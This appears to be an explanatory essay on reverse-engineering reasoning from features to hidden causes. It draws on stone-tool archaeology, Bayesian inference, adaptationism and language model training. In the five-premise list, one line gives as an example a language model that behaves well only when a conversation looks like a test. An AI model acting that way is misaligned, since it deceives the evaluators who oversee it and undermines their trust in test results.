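# Inferring Hidden Causes from Observed Features: The Reverse-Engineering Argument

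## Working backwards from outputs to hidden causes

The reverse-engineering argument infers a hidden process from a feature that the process produced. Biologists use it to reason from the shape of a tooth to what natural selection favoured, and AI researchers use it to reason from the text a language model writes to the training that shaped the model. The argument has five premises and can fail at any of them. Working out what somebody used a stone tool for is an older practice with the same basic form and much of the same difficulty.

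At Qesem Cave in Israel, where people lived between about 420,000 and 200,000 years ago, excavators found twenty-nine stone balls, some of them split in half. Early humans made such balls for some two million years, and archaeologists still disagree about whether they were finished tools, meant for throwing at prey or pounding food, or leftovers, such as cores from which a toolmaker had already struck all the useful flakes. Assaf, Caricola and colleagues (2020), in *Shaped stone balls were used for bone marrow extraction*, studied ten of the balls that still bore traces of use. These weigh between 318 and 1,042 grams, which suits both throwing and pounding, so their weight does little to show how they were used. The edges gave better evidence. Under the microscope, nine of the ten had tiny flake scars along their ridges, and eight carried crushed bone, fat or collagen.

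The team then had an experienced stoneworker make three replicas, and five people used them to crack cow and sheep bones on a stone anvil. The ridges of the replicas acquired similar rounding, polish and smears of fat. Assaf and colleagues concluded that people at Qesem used the balls to break fresh bones for their marrow. Unlike the ancient balls, the replicas never lost larger flakes, perhaps because the experimenters struck differently or stopped sooner.

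The case illustrates most of the vocabulary. An *output* is any observable feature of a system, such as a scarred ridge or a smear of fat here, or a behaviour, an auction bid or a piece of generated text elsewhere. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity or structure that an investigator infers from outputs, here the use of the ball. A *selection process* is any process that keeps or strengthens variants according to their results, such as people trying out stones and dropping the poor ones. Its *objective* is the criterion it selects by, here presumably how well a stone opens a bone. A process can have an objective that nobody has in mind. A *constraint* limits which variants can arise or be reached, whatever the objective. The limestone around Qesem is weathered and weak, and local stones broke when the team tried to work them, so a toolmaker could hardly have made a good ball from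 that rock.

### Forward and inverse problems

A forward problem runs from cause to output: hand someone a stone ball and a cow's femur, and see what happens to the ridge. An inverse problem runs the other way, from the ridge to what someone did with it. Gautheron (2025), in *Inverse Problems for Philosophers*, connects the two by Bayes' rule. Where *M* is a model of the hidden cause and *O* the observed outcome,

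P(M | O) = P(O | M) × P(M) / P(O).

The forward problem is to estimate P(O | M), the probability of the outcome if the model is right. Replica experiments do this for stone tools. The inverse problem is to find P(M | O), the probability that the model is right given the outcome. To solve it, the investigator also needs P(M), a judgement of how probable the model was before seeing the outcome.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each ball was used either to break bones or to pound plants, that the two uses are equally probable at the start, and that each use rounds the ridges on 60 percent of balls. Finding a rounded ridge then doesn't change the odds. Suppose also that bone fat survives on 40 percent of the balls used to break bones and accidentally gets onto 2 percent of those used to pound plants. Finding fat on a ball then raises the probability that it was used to break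 bones from 50 percent to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or about 95 percent.

The rounded ridge in this example doesn't help identify the cause because several causes fit it. Real edges have the same problem. *An experimental approach on dynamic occlusal fingerprint analysis to simulate use-wear localisation* notes that trampling and soil movement can alter or destroy the marks of use. More balls with rounded ridges would not help, since both causes predict them equally often. Identifiability is the question of whether the outputs can single out one cause even in principle.

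The model may also be wrong. Bayes' rule divides the probability among only the causes someone listed, using forward estimates that may come from the wrong material. Taipale, Lepers and Rots (2026), in *‘Blind’ perspectives on microwear formation on southern African lithic raw materials*, tested how much this matters. Lepers made flakes from five kinds of rock and used each flake for fifteen to twenty minutes on one of six tasks, such as cutting reed, scraping hide or digging. Taipale, who knew nothing about the individual tools, examined twenty-two of them with only flint and quartz reference tools for comparison. The table gives the share of correct answers after both low and high magnification, with half-marks for partly correct ones.

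| Rock | Tools | Used or unused | Which edge | Motion | Material worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicified mudstone | 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Hornfels | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Quartz | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Quartzite | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dolerite | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mudstone and hornfels chip much as flint does, and the flint reference worked tolerably well for them. Even on these rocks, Taipale was less successful at identifying what a tool had touched than at telling whether it had been used. Some errors came from the reference itself. She mistook a hornfels flake that had scraped wood for a hide scraper because its edge was heavily rounded. That would be a reasonable reading on flint, but hornfels rounds quickly whatever it touches. On dolerite, a coarse volcanic rock, she looked for flint-like scars and polish and mostly missed the marks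 that were there, though she could find scars once she knew which edge had been used. The figures are rough because the test had one analyst and only three dolerite flakes. Dolerite was also the rock she had least experience with, so the test cannot separate the effect of a poor reference from that of inexperience. The hornfels error still shows that a wrong model can produce a definite, plausible answer that contains no sign of the mistake.

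The search may also be too large to carry out. Testing five rocks on six tasks, at roughly one duration, already required thirty flakes. Adding a second duration would double that to sixty, and adding a second way of holding the tool would double it again to 120. Statistical models grow similarly, and Gautheron notes that solving inverse problems often involves intractable computations, so researchers have to settle for approximations.

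Delatte (2025), in *The Role of Unobservables in Statistics and Econometrics*, argues that recovering anything hidden takes information that the data do not contain. A statistical model that includes only observed variables can only describe, but the data can refute any of its assumptions. Hidden variables make explanation possible, but they bring assumptions that the data can never fully test. For the Qesem balls, one such assumption is that bone marked limestone 300,000 years ago as it does today, which few people would dispute. The assumptions needed to infer an animal's evolutionary past or the inside of a neural network are much easier to dispute.

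### Objective, constraints and mechanism

Someone who asks for the hidden cause of a feature may be asking about the objective of the selection process, the constraints on that process, or the internal mechanism, meaning the arrangement of parts that produces the thing's behavior. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, and the stone balls show why they should not.

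If Assaf and colleagues are right about the marrow, they have recovered the purpose of the people who collected the balls, who probably did not make them. All the wear lies on top of a patina, a weathered surface that forms on stone through long exposure. Someone therefore shaped the balls, and perhaps used and abandoned them, well before anyone carried them into the cave. This means two selection processes acted on the same stones. The makers' choices explain the round, ridged form, and the collectors' choices explain why stones of that form ended up at Qesem. Assaf and colleagues accept that the patina hides the original function, yet in their introduction they also infer that the makers gave the balls this form for striking things. The wear does not support that inference. It has to rest on how well the replicas performed, which does not show that the balls were made for that task.

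Knowing how the balls were used also doesn't reveal the constraints on making them. All but one are limestone or dolomite, although the cave held hundreds of thousands of pieces of flint. Carbonate rock may make a better hammer, or it may just have been what earlier people had left lying about. To learn about the limits on manufacture, the team had to survey the local geology and try out the stone. They found that the balls probably came from elsewhere, which would be equally true if the balls had been missiles.

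A ball might break a bone by its weight or by concentrating the blow on a ridge. Assaf and colleagues credit the ridges, which natural cobbles lack. In their trials, the medium-sized limestone replica weighed 806 grams and one cobble weighed 875, so greater weight could not explain any advantage the replica had over that cobble. But a ridge that cracks bones would crack nuts too, so knowing how the ball works does not tell us what it was for.

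How much of a mechanism an observer can recover depends partly on which outputs they record. Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* gives the example of two old IBM computers, the 709 and the 7090. They ran the same software, but the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors. An observer who saw only the results of the programs could learn what the machines computed but not which one had tubes. Running speed and the pattern of breakdowns would reveal the difference.

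### Reverse engineering with and without a designer

The name of the argument comes from engineering. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) defined reverse engineering as the interpretation of an existing artifact through "an analysis of the design considerations that must have governed its creation". In his example, Raytheon wants to compete with a device made by General Electric. Its engineers buy several of the devices, run them, x-ray them, take them apart and ask about every part, such as why the wires are so heavy or why there is a second layer of insulation. They presume that General Electric had a reason for everything it put in. Even so, the work is harder than building. Dennett attributes this to Valentino Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", according to which it is easier to deduce what a machine will do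 from known parts than to deduce hidden parts from what it does.

An investigator who presumes that an object's parts are there for a reason can treat good performance as evidence of purpose. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, applies this reasoning to objects whose makers are long dead. The Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets, because the rotation periods of its wheels fit the planetary motions that astronomers of the time knew. Poor performance is evidence against a proposed purpose. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought that the *cerce*, a device for building cathedral vaults, was movable staging. John Fitchen objected that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it would have left irregularities that nobody finds in the vaults.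 He concluded that it was an adjustable template.

Dennett also gives an example of the limits of this reasoning. He remarks that old flat irons work much better as bookends than as irons, at least compared with modern irons. Someone who inferred each object's purpose from what it does best would be right about the irons' present use but wrong about their history.

The definition needs repair when there was no designer, because then nobody had any considerations. Dennett puts natural selection in the designer's place and keeps the same method. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij distinguish the reverse engineering of substances from that of computers, and deny that either makes sense for things nobody engineered. They have a point if the investigator carries over all of Raytheon's presumptions. But the investigator can still make a weaker argument by assuming only that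 a process kept some variants and discarded others, and asking what made the difference.

The presumption that each part has one function is the least reliable one when the system evolved. Human engineers worry about unforeseen side effects, so they isolate subsystems from one another and give each a single function. Dennett observes that evolution has no foresight and does not isolate subsystems in this way. Most designs with harmful interactions fail, but occasionally an interaction is useful and selection can keep it, so some parts end up with several functions. An investigator who stops at the first good explanation of what such a part is for may have found only one of them.

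Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that offspring inherit those differences, and that the differences are linked to how many offspring each member has. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and the effect compounds. If one individual in a hundred carries a variant that brings 5 percent more offspring, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, and carriers make up half the population after about 94 generations, leaving chance aside. The objective is reproductive success, though no organism has to aim for it. The supply of mutations is one of the constraints, because selection can act only on variants that have arisen.

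Language model training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of text. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the fragment that actually came next. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process many times. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes whole answers or carries out tasks, a *reward function* (a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action) scores the results, and the program changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable.

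Training resembles natural selection in that it strengthens whatever worked without recording why. But people choose the training objective, so developers can look up the loss and the reward function, while a biologist has to infer what selection favoured from the organism, its relatives and its surroundings. Developers still cannot tell from the objective which mechanism the training produced, so they also face an inverse problem.

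## The argument, premise by premise

The reverse-engineering argument has five premises and a conclusion about which objective, under which constraints, produced a feature. Each premise below comes with a case in which it fails.

1. *Shaping.* The system came from a process that kept or discarded variants according to their results. This fails for a stone that a river rounded, since nothing picked out the rounder stones.
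2. *Fit.* The process had enough variation, time and strength to bring the feature near the best available under its constraints. This fails for an animal whose ancestors reached a cold climate so recently that it still has a thin coat.
3. *Attribution.* The process acted on this feature, and not on something tied to it. This fails for the whiteness of bone, a by-product of the minerals that make bone hard.
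4. *Discrimination.* Rival pairs of objective and constraint would have produced a different feature. This fails for the rounded ridge on a stone ball if breaking bones and pounding plants round ridges equally often.
5. *Independence from the observer.* Nothing shaped the output to look a certain way to whoever reads it. This fails for a language model that behaves well only when a conversation looks like a test.

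Therefore, the feature is evidence for one pair of objective and constraint over its rivals.

Each hypothesis pairs an objective with constraints because an objective alone predicts very little. Suppose an archaeologist finds a stone with a blunt edge. Its maker may have wanted a hammer and had good flint, or wanted a knife and had only crumbly limestone. Biologists disagree about how to treat explanations of the second kind, which attribute a feature to constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, optimality modelers, who predict a feature by finding the best option under stated constraints, usually treat the constraints as background. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who in 1979 attacked the habit of explaining traits by selection alone, treated constraints as rival explanations. Comparing pairs allows for both views, because two pairs can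 share constraints and differ in objective, or share an objective and differ in constraints.

Fit is a much stronger premise than Shaping. The same encyclopedia entry describes three claims about any trait that Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober distinguish. The weakest is that natural selection played some role in the trait's evolution, which is true of most traits. A stronger claim is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than any alternative that would not require a different sort of organism. Fit is close to this last claim, and genetics can make it false. For example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, but two such parents will have some children with no copies and some with two, so selection cannot give everybody the best combination. Defenders of optimality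 reply that new mutations remove such obstacles in the long run. They can, if the right mutations occur and the environment stays stable for long enough, but only evidence about the particular case can settle whether they did.

### The argument in probabilities

Let H₁, H₂ and so on stand for the rival pairs, and F for the observed feature. Bayes' rule, with its denominator written out, is then

P(H₁ | F) = P(F | H₁) P(H₁) / [P(F | H₁) P(H₁) + P(F | H₂) P(H₂) + …].

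Dividing the result for one pair by the result for another removes the long denominator:

P(H₁ | F) / P(H₂ | F) = [P(F | H₁) / P(F | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the feature favours one pair over the other. Discrimination holds when this ratio is far from 1.

Suppose the archaeologist now finds a stone with a sharp edge and considers two uses, cutting and hammering, with the same raw material in both cases. A cutter would have a sharp edge with probability 0.9 and a hammer with probability 0.05. If she thought the two uses equally probable beforehand, the probability that the stone was a cutter is

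(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

A colleague then points out that people also scraped hides, and that a scraper would have a sharp edge with probability 0.9 too. With equal priors over the three uses, the probability that the stone was a cutter is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.49. The stone and the two original likelihoods haven't changed, but her confidence has roughly halved because she is now considering a third use.

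Some of that drop comes from the priors, since the cutter started at one half in the first calculation and at one third in the second. If she leaves the cutter at one half and gives the hammer and the scraper a quarter each, the cutter's probability still falls to about 0.65. In all three calculations, the edge is 18 times as likely on a cutter as on a hammer, so it is strong evidence against a hammer, but it doesn't help her decide between a cutter and a scraper.

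Fossils raise the same difficulty. The foot of *Archaeopteryx*, an early feathered relative of birds, is suited to grasping. Matsumoto (2021), in *Making Sense of the Relationship Between Adaptive Thinking and Heuristics*, uses it to show how little we can infer from this about how the animal lived. If the foot evolved to grasp branches, the animal perched, which suggests a life adapted to flight. If it evolved to seize prey, the animal hunted on the ground. Someone who compared perching only with walking would overlook hunting and take the foot as strong evidence for perching.

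The other premises affect the calculation through the likelihoods. The figure of 0.9 for a cutter depends on the assumption that the maker's purpose governed the edge. Suppose this is true of only half the stones, and the rest broke by accident and have a sharp edge 30 percent of the time, whatever anyone later did with them. The probability of a sharp edge is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for a cutter and 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.175 for a hammer. The likelihood ratio drops from 18 to about 3.4, and in the two-way comparison the probability that the stone is a cutter drops from 0.95 to 0.77. If every edge were an accident, the ratio would be 1 and a sharp edge would not help distinguish a cutter from a hammer. Doubts about Shaping, Fit or Attribution weaken an inference in this way even when nobody can name a better rival hypothesis.

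A failure of Independence can weaken the inference more. Suppose half the stones passed through a dealer who knows that collectors pay more for knives, and who grinds edges until 90 percent of his stock is sharp. A hammer now has a sharp edge with probability 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475, and a cutter still has one with probability 0.9. The ratio is only 1.9, because the dealer deliberately produces the feature that the buyer looks for, whereas accidents produce it only occasionally.

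### Inference to the best explanation and the design argument

The archaeologist is reasoning abductively. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) defines abductive reasoning as evaluating theories at least partly by how well they would explain the data if they were true. The usual slogan for it, "inference to the best explanation", comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Reverse engineering is a special case. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each inferred that an undiscovered planet was pulling on it, and astronomers then found Neptune. This was a good inference to the best explanation, but it didn't use Shaping, Fit or Attribution, because no process had kept or discarded orbits by their results.

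The narrower argument needs extra premises, but they reduce its reliance on judgments about which explanation is better. Philosophers have had trouble saying what makes one explanation better than another. The standard answer lists virtues such as simplicity, generality and coherence with established theories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) says none of them is particularly well understood. An investigator who knows something about the selection process can replace much of the appeal to these virtues with a forward problem, asking how often a given pair would produce the feature. Simplicity may still influence the priors.

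The textbook rule for inference to the best explanation is to infer that the best available explanation is true. But the available explanations may all be false, and then the best of them is only what Bas van Fraassen calls "the best of a bad lot". One repair is to require that the best explanation also be good enough in its own right, though nobody has a settled standard for that. Theo Kuipers proposed drawing a weaker, comparative conclusion, that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others considered. The reverse-engineering argument also draws a comparative conclusion for this reason, but its conclusion is about evidence, not closeness to the truth.

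The theological design argument also starts from features that look well made for something. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God*, the universe has some observable property, the property is persuasive evidence of design or purpose, and the best explanation of it is an intelligent designer. The argument therefore concludes that a shaping agent exists, whereas reverse engineering starts from the premise that a shaping process exists. That premise needs its own support, and the conclusion concerns what the process favoured and what limited it. Dennett's engineers at Raytheon already know that General Electric exists when they take its device apart. A biologist likewise has evidence for natural selection from heredity, fossils and experiments before examining any particular foot. Creationists who use the biological version of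 the design argument reject natural selection as a premise. Sober (2018), in *The Design Argument*, describes them as holding that it cannot be the right explanation of complex adaptive features.

The two arguments share a weakness, since both rely on auxiliary assumptions. To say how probable an eye is if a designer made it, someone has to assume what the designer wanted and was able to do. Sober argues that restrictions on such assumptions make the design argument inherently defective. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) replies that his restrictions would also rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning, and that the argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence. A biologist who estimates P(F | H) also has to make assumptions, about past environments and available mutations, but other evidence can often help test them. Robert Brandon listed five things that an explanation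 by adaptation should document: that selection occurred, what in the environment caused it, that offspring inherited the trait, how the population was structured, and which form of the trait came first. Robert Richardson used this list to criticize evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain the human mind by the selection pressures on our ancestors, arguing that its practitioners seldom supply such details.

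### Adaptive thinking

Evolutionary psychologists often claim to use a safer method than reverse engineering, called adaptive thinking. They begin with a problem that ancestral humans faced and predict the mental mechanism that selection would have produced to solve it. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of the field, thought this method avoided the charge of inventing stories after the fact, because the researcher predicts the mechanism before looking for it.

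David Buss's theory of jealousy is a well-known example. A man cannot be certain that he is the father of his partner's child, so her sexual infidelity might lead him to raise another man's offspring. A woman knows which children are hers, but if her partner becomes attached to someone else, she may lose his help in raising them. Buss predicted that men would be more alert to sexual infidelity and women to emotional infidelity. He and his colleagues asked people to imagine both kinds, recorded their choices and their bodily signs of stress, and reported the predicted difference. Matsumoto objects that this shows a difference in jealous reactions, not that separate inherited mechanisms cause it. The objection is fair, though the opposite result would have counted against Buss's theory.

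The philosopher Rellihan (2012), in *Adaptationism and Adaptive Thinking in Evolutionary Psychology*, makes a more general case against the forward inference. People who use this inference usually justify it by saying that the mind is too complex and well organised to have arisen without selection. Rellihan accepts this but argues that knowing selection produced the mind is not enough to predict what it produced. That prediction also requires what he calls strong adaptationism, the view that selection pressures largely determine the path a population takes, so that someone who knew the pressures could work out where the population would end up.

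An adaptive landscape illustrates this point. It is a map on which each location is a possible combination of traits and the height is the fitness of an organism that has them. Selection moves a population uphill. If the landscape has a single smooth peak, the starting point hardly matters, because every uphill path leads to that peak. If it has many peaks, a population climbs whichever one is nearby and may stay there even if a higher peak lies across a valley.

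A fitness landscape has more peaks when the value of one trait depends on others. Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin modelled this with N components, each interacting with K others. When K is 0, there is one peak. When every component interacts with all the rest, each combination in effect gets its own random fitness, and it has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being a peak, meaning that it beats the N neighbours that differ from it in one component. With 100 components that have two versions each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations and therefore about 2¹⁰⁰ / 101, or 10²⁸, peaks. Even slight interaction produces many peaks if there are many components. With 1,024 components, each interacting with just one other, the model has about 10⁴⁸ peaks. Rellihan takes real landscapes to be rugged in this way, although a model with random interactions can't establish how rugged the human landscape was.

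He also argues that strong adaptationism depends on doubtful assumptions about heritable variation, which would have to be small, unbiased in direction and plentiful. If offspring could differ greatly from their parents, a population could jump across a valley in the fitness landscape, and the local slope would no longer determine its route. If mutations favoured some directions, the population might move in those directions. If useful variants were rare, it could stall before reaching a peak. Rellihan thinks it unlikely that all three conditions generally hold, and even less likely that they held in early human populations.

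This objection does less harm to the backward inference. Suppose an objective has ten equally accessible solutions, and the observed feature is one of them. Someone predicting the feature from the objective would be right one time in ten. But if a rival objective would produce the feature only one time in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1, and the feature is strong evidence for the first objective over the rival. An investigator who starts with the feature already knows which peak the population climbed. She still needs Fit, in the weak sense that the population is near some peak, and a rough estimate of how often rival objectives would produce the same feature. Ruggedness makes that estimate harder.

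Some defenders reply that adaptive thinking is only a heuristic for finding hypotheses worth testing, and that a hypothesis's origin does not matter if it later passes a good test. Rellihan answers that heuristics are just less reliable inferences. A procedure that yields true beliefs 80 percent of the time counts as a reliable inference, and one that does so 20 percent of the time might count as a useful heuristic, but someone has to show that adaptive thinking reaches even 20 percent. Matsumoto adds that a poor source of hypotheses can distort the tests, because researchers tend to measure whatever is important in their model.

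Edouard Machery, another defender, suggests that psychologists combine the two directions by using known traits to infer past pressures, then using those pressures to predict traits that nobody has yet looked for. This can work if the new prediction could turn out false even if the original observation is correct. A researcher might infer from modern women's preferences what ancestral women preferred, and from that how ancestral men must have competed. If the researcher then confirms that modern men behave as modern women prefer, the inferences about the past have added nothing.

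*Perverse engineering* argues that reverse engineering can't establish whether selection favoured a trait or why, because it wrongly assumes that all traits selected for the same function share some nontrivial property. This is a serious problem for anyone who reasons that a trait must be an adaptation for a task because it is well designed for it, which is how Rellihan formulates the backward inference. The five-premise version doesn't need such a property. Wings and parachutes of skin may have little in common, but each can still be more probable if selection favoured staying in the air than if it favoured digging. The criticism does show that good performance alone can't replace this comparison of probabilities.

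### Unconceived alternatives

A comparison includes only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Dellsén mentions that a burning object goes out in a vacuum, which Lavoisier's theory explains by the lack of oxygen. The older phlogiston theory could explain this too, because it held that burning releases a substance into the air, and a vacuum has no air to receive it. A chemist who had never heard of oxygen could have counted the experiment as support for phlogiston, much as the archaeologist counted the edge as support for a cutter before anyone mentioned scrapers.

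The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this is the normal condition of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he concedes that today's theories are better confirmed than any rivals scientists have developed. He worries about rivals that nobody has yet developed and that the present evidence would support about as well. Later evidence could distinguish these rivals from the accepted theory, so they need not be observationally equivalent to it. His argument requires only that such a rival probably exists whenever scientists have to decide what to believe, and he takes the history of science as evidence that one usually does.

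Reverse engineering seems especially vulnerable to this problem, because an investigator can overlook an objective, a constraint or a combination of the two. A popular hypothesis may also discourage people from looking for alternatives. Robert Trivers proposed in 1974 that parents and offspring are in conflict because offspring want more care than it benefits the parent to give, and many biologists came to expect a struggle over weaning. Paul Griffiths, citing a review by Patrick Bateson, points out that several studies found no aggression at weaning, and that in some species the young wean themselves or parents and young coordinate by signaling to each other. Researchers gave these findings little attention.

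An obvious remedy is to add "something else" to the list, so that it covers every possibility. But this entry makes no definite prediction. Suppose the archaeologist reserves a prior of 0.2 for uses she has not thought of and gives the cutter and the hammer 0.4 each. The probability of the cutter after seeing the edge is

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.02 + 0.2x),

where x is the probability of a sharp edge given some unknown use. She has no way to estimate x. If it is 0, the answer is 0.95, and if it is 1, the answer is 0.62. Peter Lipton hoped to avoid the problem by comparing a hypothesis directly with its own negation. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, replies with the example of a ransacked house. "Someone broke in" explains the broken lock, and "no one broke in" explains nothing, so the comparison would favour the burglary however many better explanations had gone unmentioned.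 Almost any hypothesis would beat its negation in the same way.

Philip Kitcher responds that the bare possibility of a rival should not shake anyone's confidence until somebody produces one. That seems too quick when the list of rivals is short and nobody has tried hard to extend it. Dellsén gives a better version of the reply in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, where the probability that a theory has undiscovered rivals depends on factors such as how the scientific community is organised and how long ago the theory appeared. A failure to find rivals is some evidence that there are none if many capable people have spent decades looking, but hardly any if one person has looked briefly.

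Comparative support doesn't depend on how that dispute ends, because the ratio of the cutter's likelihood to the hammer's contains no term for the scraper or any other use. If the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.05 are right, the edge favours the cutter over the hammer by 18 to 1, even if the stone was neither. An alternative nobody has thought of could make both hypotheses improbable without changing that ratio.

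This reply is limited, because people often want to know whether a hypothesis is probably true, not just whether it beats another one. To judge that, they need to estimate the total probability of the hypotheses missing from the list, and finding a new rival does not necessarily lower it. When the scraper hypothesis turns up, the archaeologist could take its prior from the probability she had reserved for unknown uses, or she could reset all her priors. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that on Stanford's view the reserve should stay large either way and perhaps even grow, since she has just learned that plausible uses were missing from her list.

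Knowledge of the selection process can rule out some candidate explanations, which limits how many the list could be missing. If a site has no hides, wood or plants worth scraping, an archaeologist has reason to exclude the hypothesis that a tool found there was a scraper. Developers can likewise rule out rival training objectives by looking up the one a network was trained on, but they can't rule out rival mechanisms this way.

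## Function or by-product: what a trait was selected for

Evolutionary biologists have argued for decades about Attribution, the premise that selection acted on the feature itself and not on something tied to it. The premise is difficult partly because a trait can be useful now without having spread because of that use. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, call a trait *adaptive* if it now helps its bearers survive and reproduce, and an *adaptation* if it exists because selection favoured it. They give the human appendix, which once housed bacteria that digested cellulose, as an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. Reading is the opposite case, since it is very useful in most modern societies but spread within a few thousand years and probably relies on much older mental abilities.

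A trait may also have had several uses over time. According to Sterelny and Griffiths, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm and only later helped them fly. The small bones that carry sound through a mammal's ear used to be jaw bones. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba called such a trait an *exaptation*, meaning an adaptation for one purpose that now serves another, and they held that a trait is an adaptation only for its first purpose. Sterelny and Griffiths disagree, arguing that flight is also part of the explanation for feathers because it kept them in use and is partly why there are so many. If they are right, "what was this selected for?" can have more than one correct answer, and someone who infers flight from a modern wing feather may be right about most of its history but wrong about how it began.

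Selection never favoured by-products, such as the redness of blood, for any effect of their own. Blushing may turn out to be an adaptation, but that would not explain why blood is red.

### The spandrels of San Marco

The best-known discussion of by-products, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979), starts with the central dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher to represent a biblical river. A dome on round arches leaves such spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, and the mosaicists used the space they had. The figures fit so well, however, that a visitor might mistakenly suppose the triangles were there to hold them.

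Dennett later objected that builders know other ways to set a dome over a square, so whoever chose this one in Venice may have been thinking of the decoration. The objection is fair, and it means that anyone who calls a feature a by-product needs evidence that the feature comes with the rest of the structure.

Gould and Lewontin have better evidence of this kind for brain size. Across the major groups of vertebrates, brain size rises roughly as body size to the power 0.66, so an animal twice as large has a brain about 1.6 times as large. They attribute this pattern to selection because it recurs in so many groups, although its purpose is unclear. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, the exponent is only 0.2 to 0.4, and Gould had once proposed an adaptive explanation for this too. Russell Lande then used breeding experiments on mice to show that selection on body size alone produces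 an exponent of 0.35, so brain size can change by about the amount seen within species without being selected for.

Besides by-products, their list of alternatives includes chance, which can spread a variant or eliminate a good one. A new mutation with a selective advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established, so one that brings 5 percent more offspring will disappear about nine times in ten. If the population size multiplied by *s* is around 1 or less, as with an advantage of 0.001 in a population of 1,000, the worse variant often takes over. In such cases the inference fails at Fit, before Attribution comes up.

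Gould and Lewontin also objected to the way biologists test adaptive explanations. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, less often, their own mates. By the third, they had almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity when it could still reduce the number of offspring they father. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might have learned that the model was a dummy, and proposed showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. He should show little aggression if Barash was right, and a lot if the earlier decline was due to learning.

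Eugene Morton and colleagues repeated the study, with variations, on eastern bluebirds and found no male aggression towards mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. They concluded that both results fitted evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

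Gould and Lewontin object that biologists keep replacing one adaptive hypothesis with another and never consider a different kind of explanation. They accept that the replacements may be right, and there is nothing wrong with trying a second hypothesis when the first one fails. The claim that some selection pressure or other explains the birds' behaviour gives no definite probability to any observation, but Morton's suggestion makes a prediction that biologists could test by counting unmated females in both species.

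### The case for adaptation

Adaptationists, who explain evolution mainly by natural selection, accept that by-products exist. Their main argument is that a complex structure well suited to a task is very unlikely to arise unless selection favoured it for performing that task. George Williams, whose 1966 book is the usual starting point, wanted biologists to use the concept of adaptation less freely. *Evolutionary Psychology is Falsifiable* (2026) recounts that he required a proposed adaptation to show reliability, economy, efficiency and improbable precision for a particular function. Richard Dawkins's test, quoted in the University of Basel's *Surviving in an Ambiguous World*, is whether an organ has features that a knowledgeable engineer might have built in for a sensible purpose, such as flying or seeing.

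Such features are evidence of selection because they are far more likely to arise with it than by chance alone. Suppose an organ has twenty parts, and each has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in usable form at each attempt. All twenty will appear together on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If each part is of some use by itself and selection keeps it, the average wait is ten attempts per part, or 200 in total even if the parts have to arrive one after another. The 200-attempt figure does not apply to an organ whose parts are useless until all are present, so adaptationists have to show that useful intermediate stages existed.

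The resources a structure requires are a second kind of evidence. Many birds in New Zealand, where bats were the only native mammals before people came, stopped using flight to escape predators, and the wings of the flightless weka are now vestiges. If structures tend to decay once they stop being useful, one that requires a lot of resources and still works well is probably useful. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, quotes Dennett's warning that biologists have repeatedly been baffled by apparently bad design and then found that they had underestimated it.

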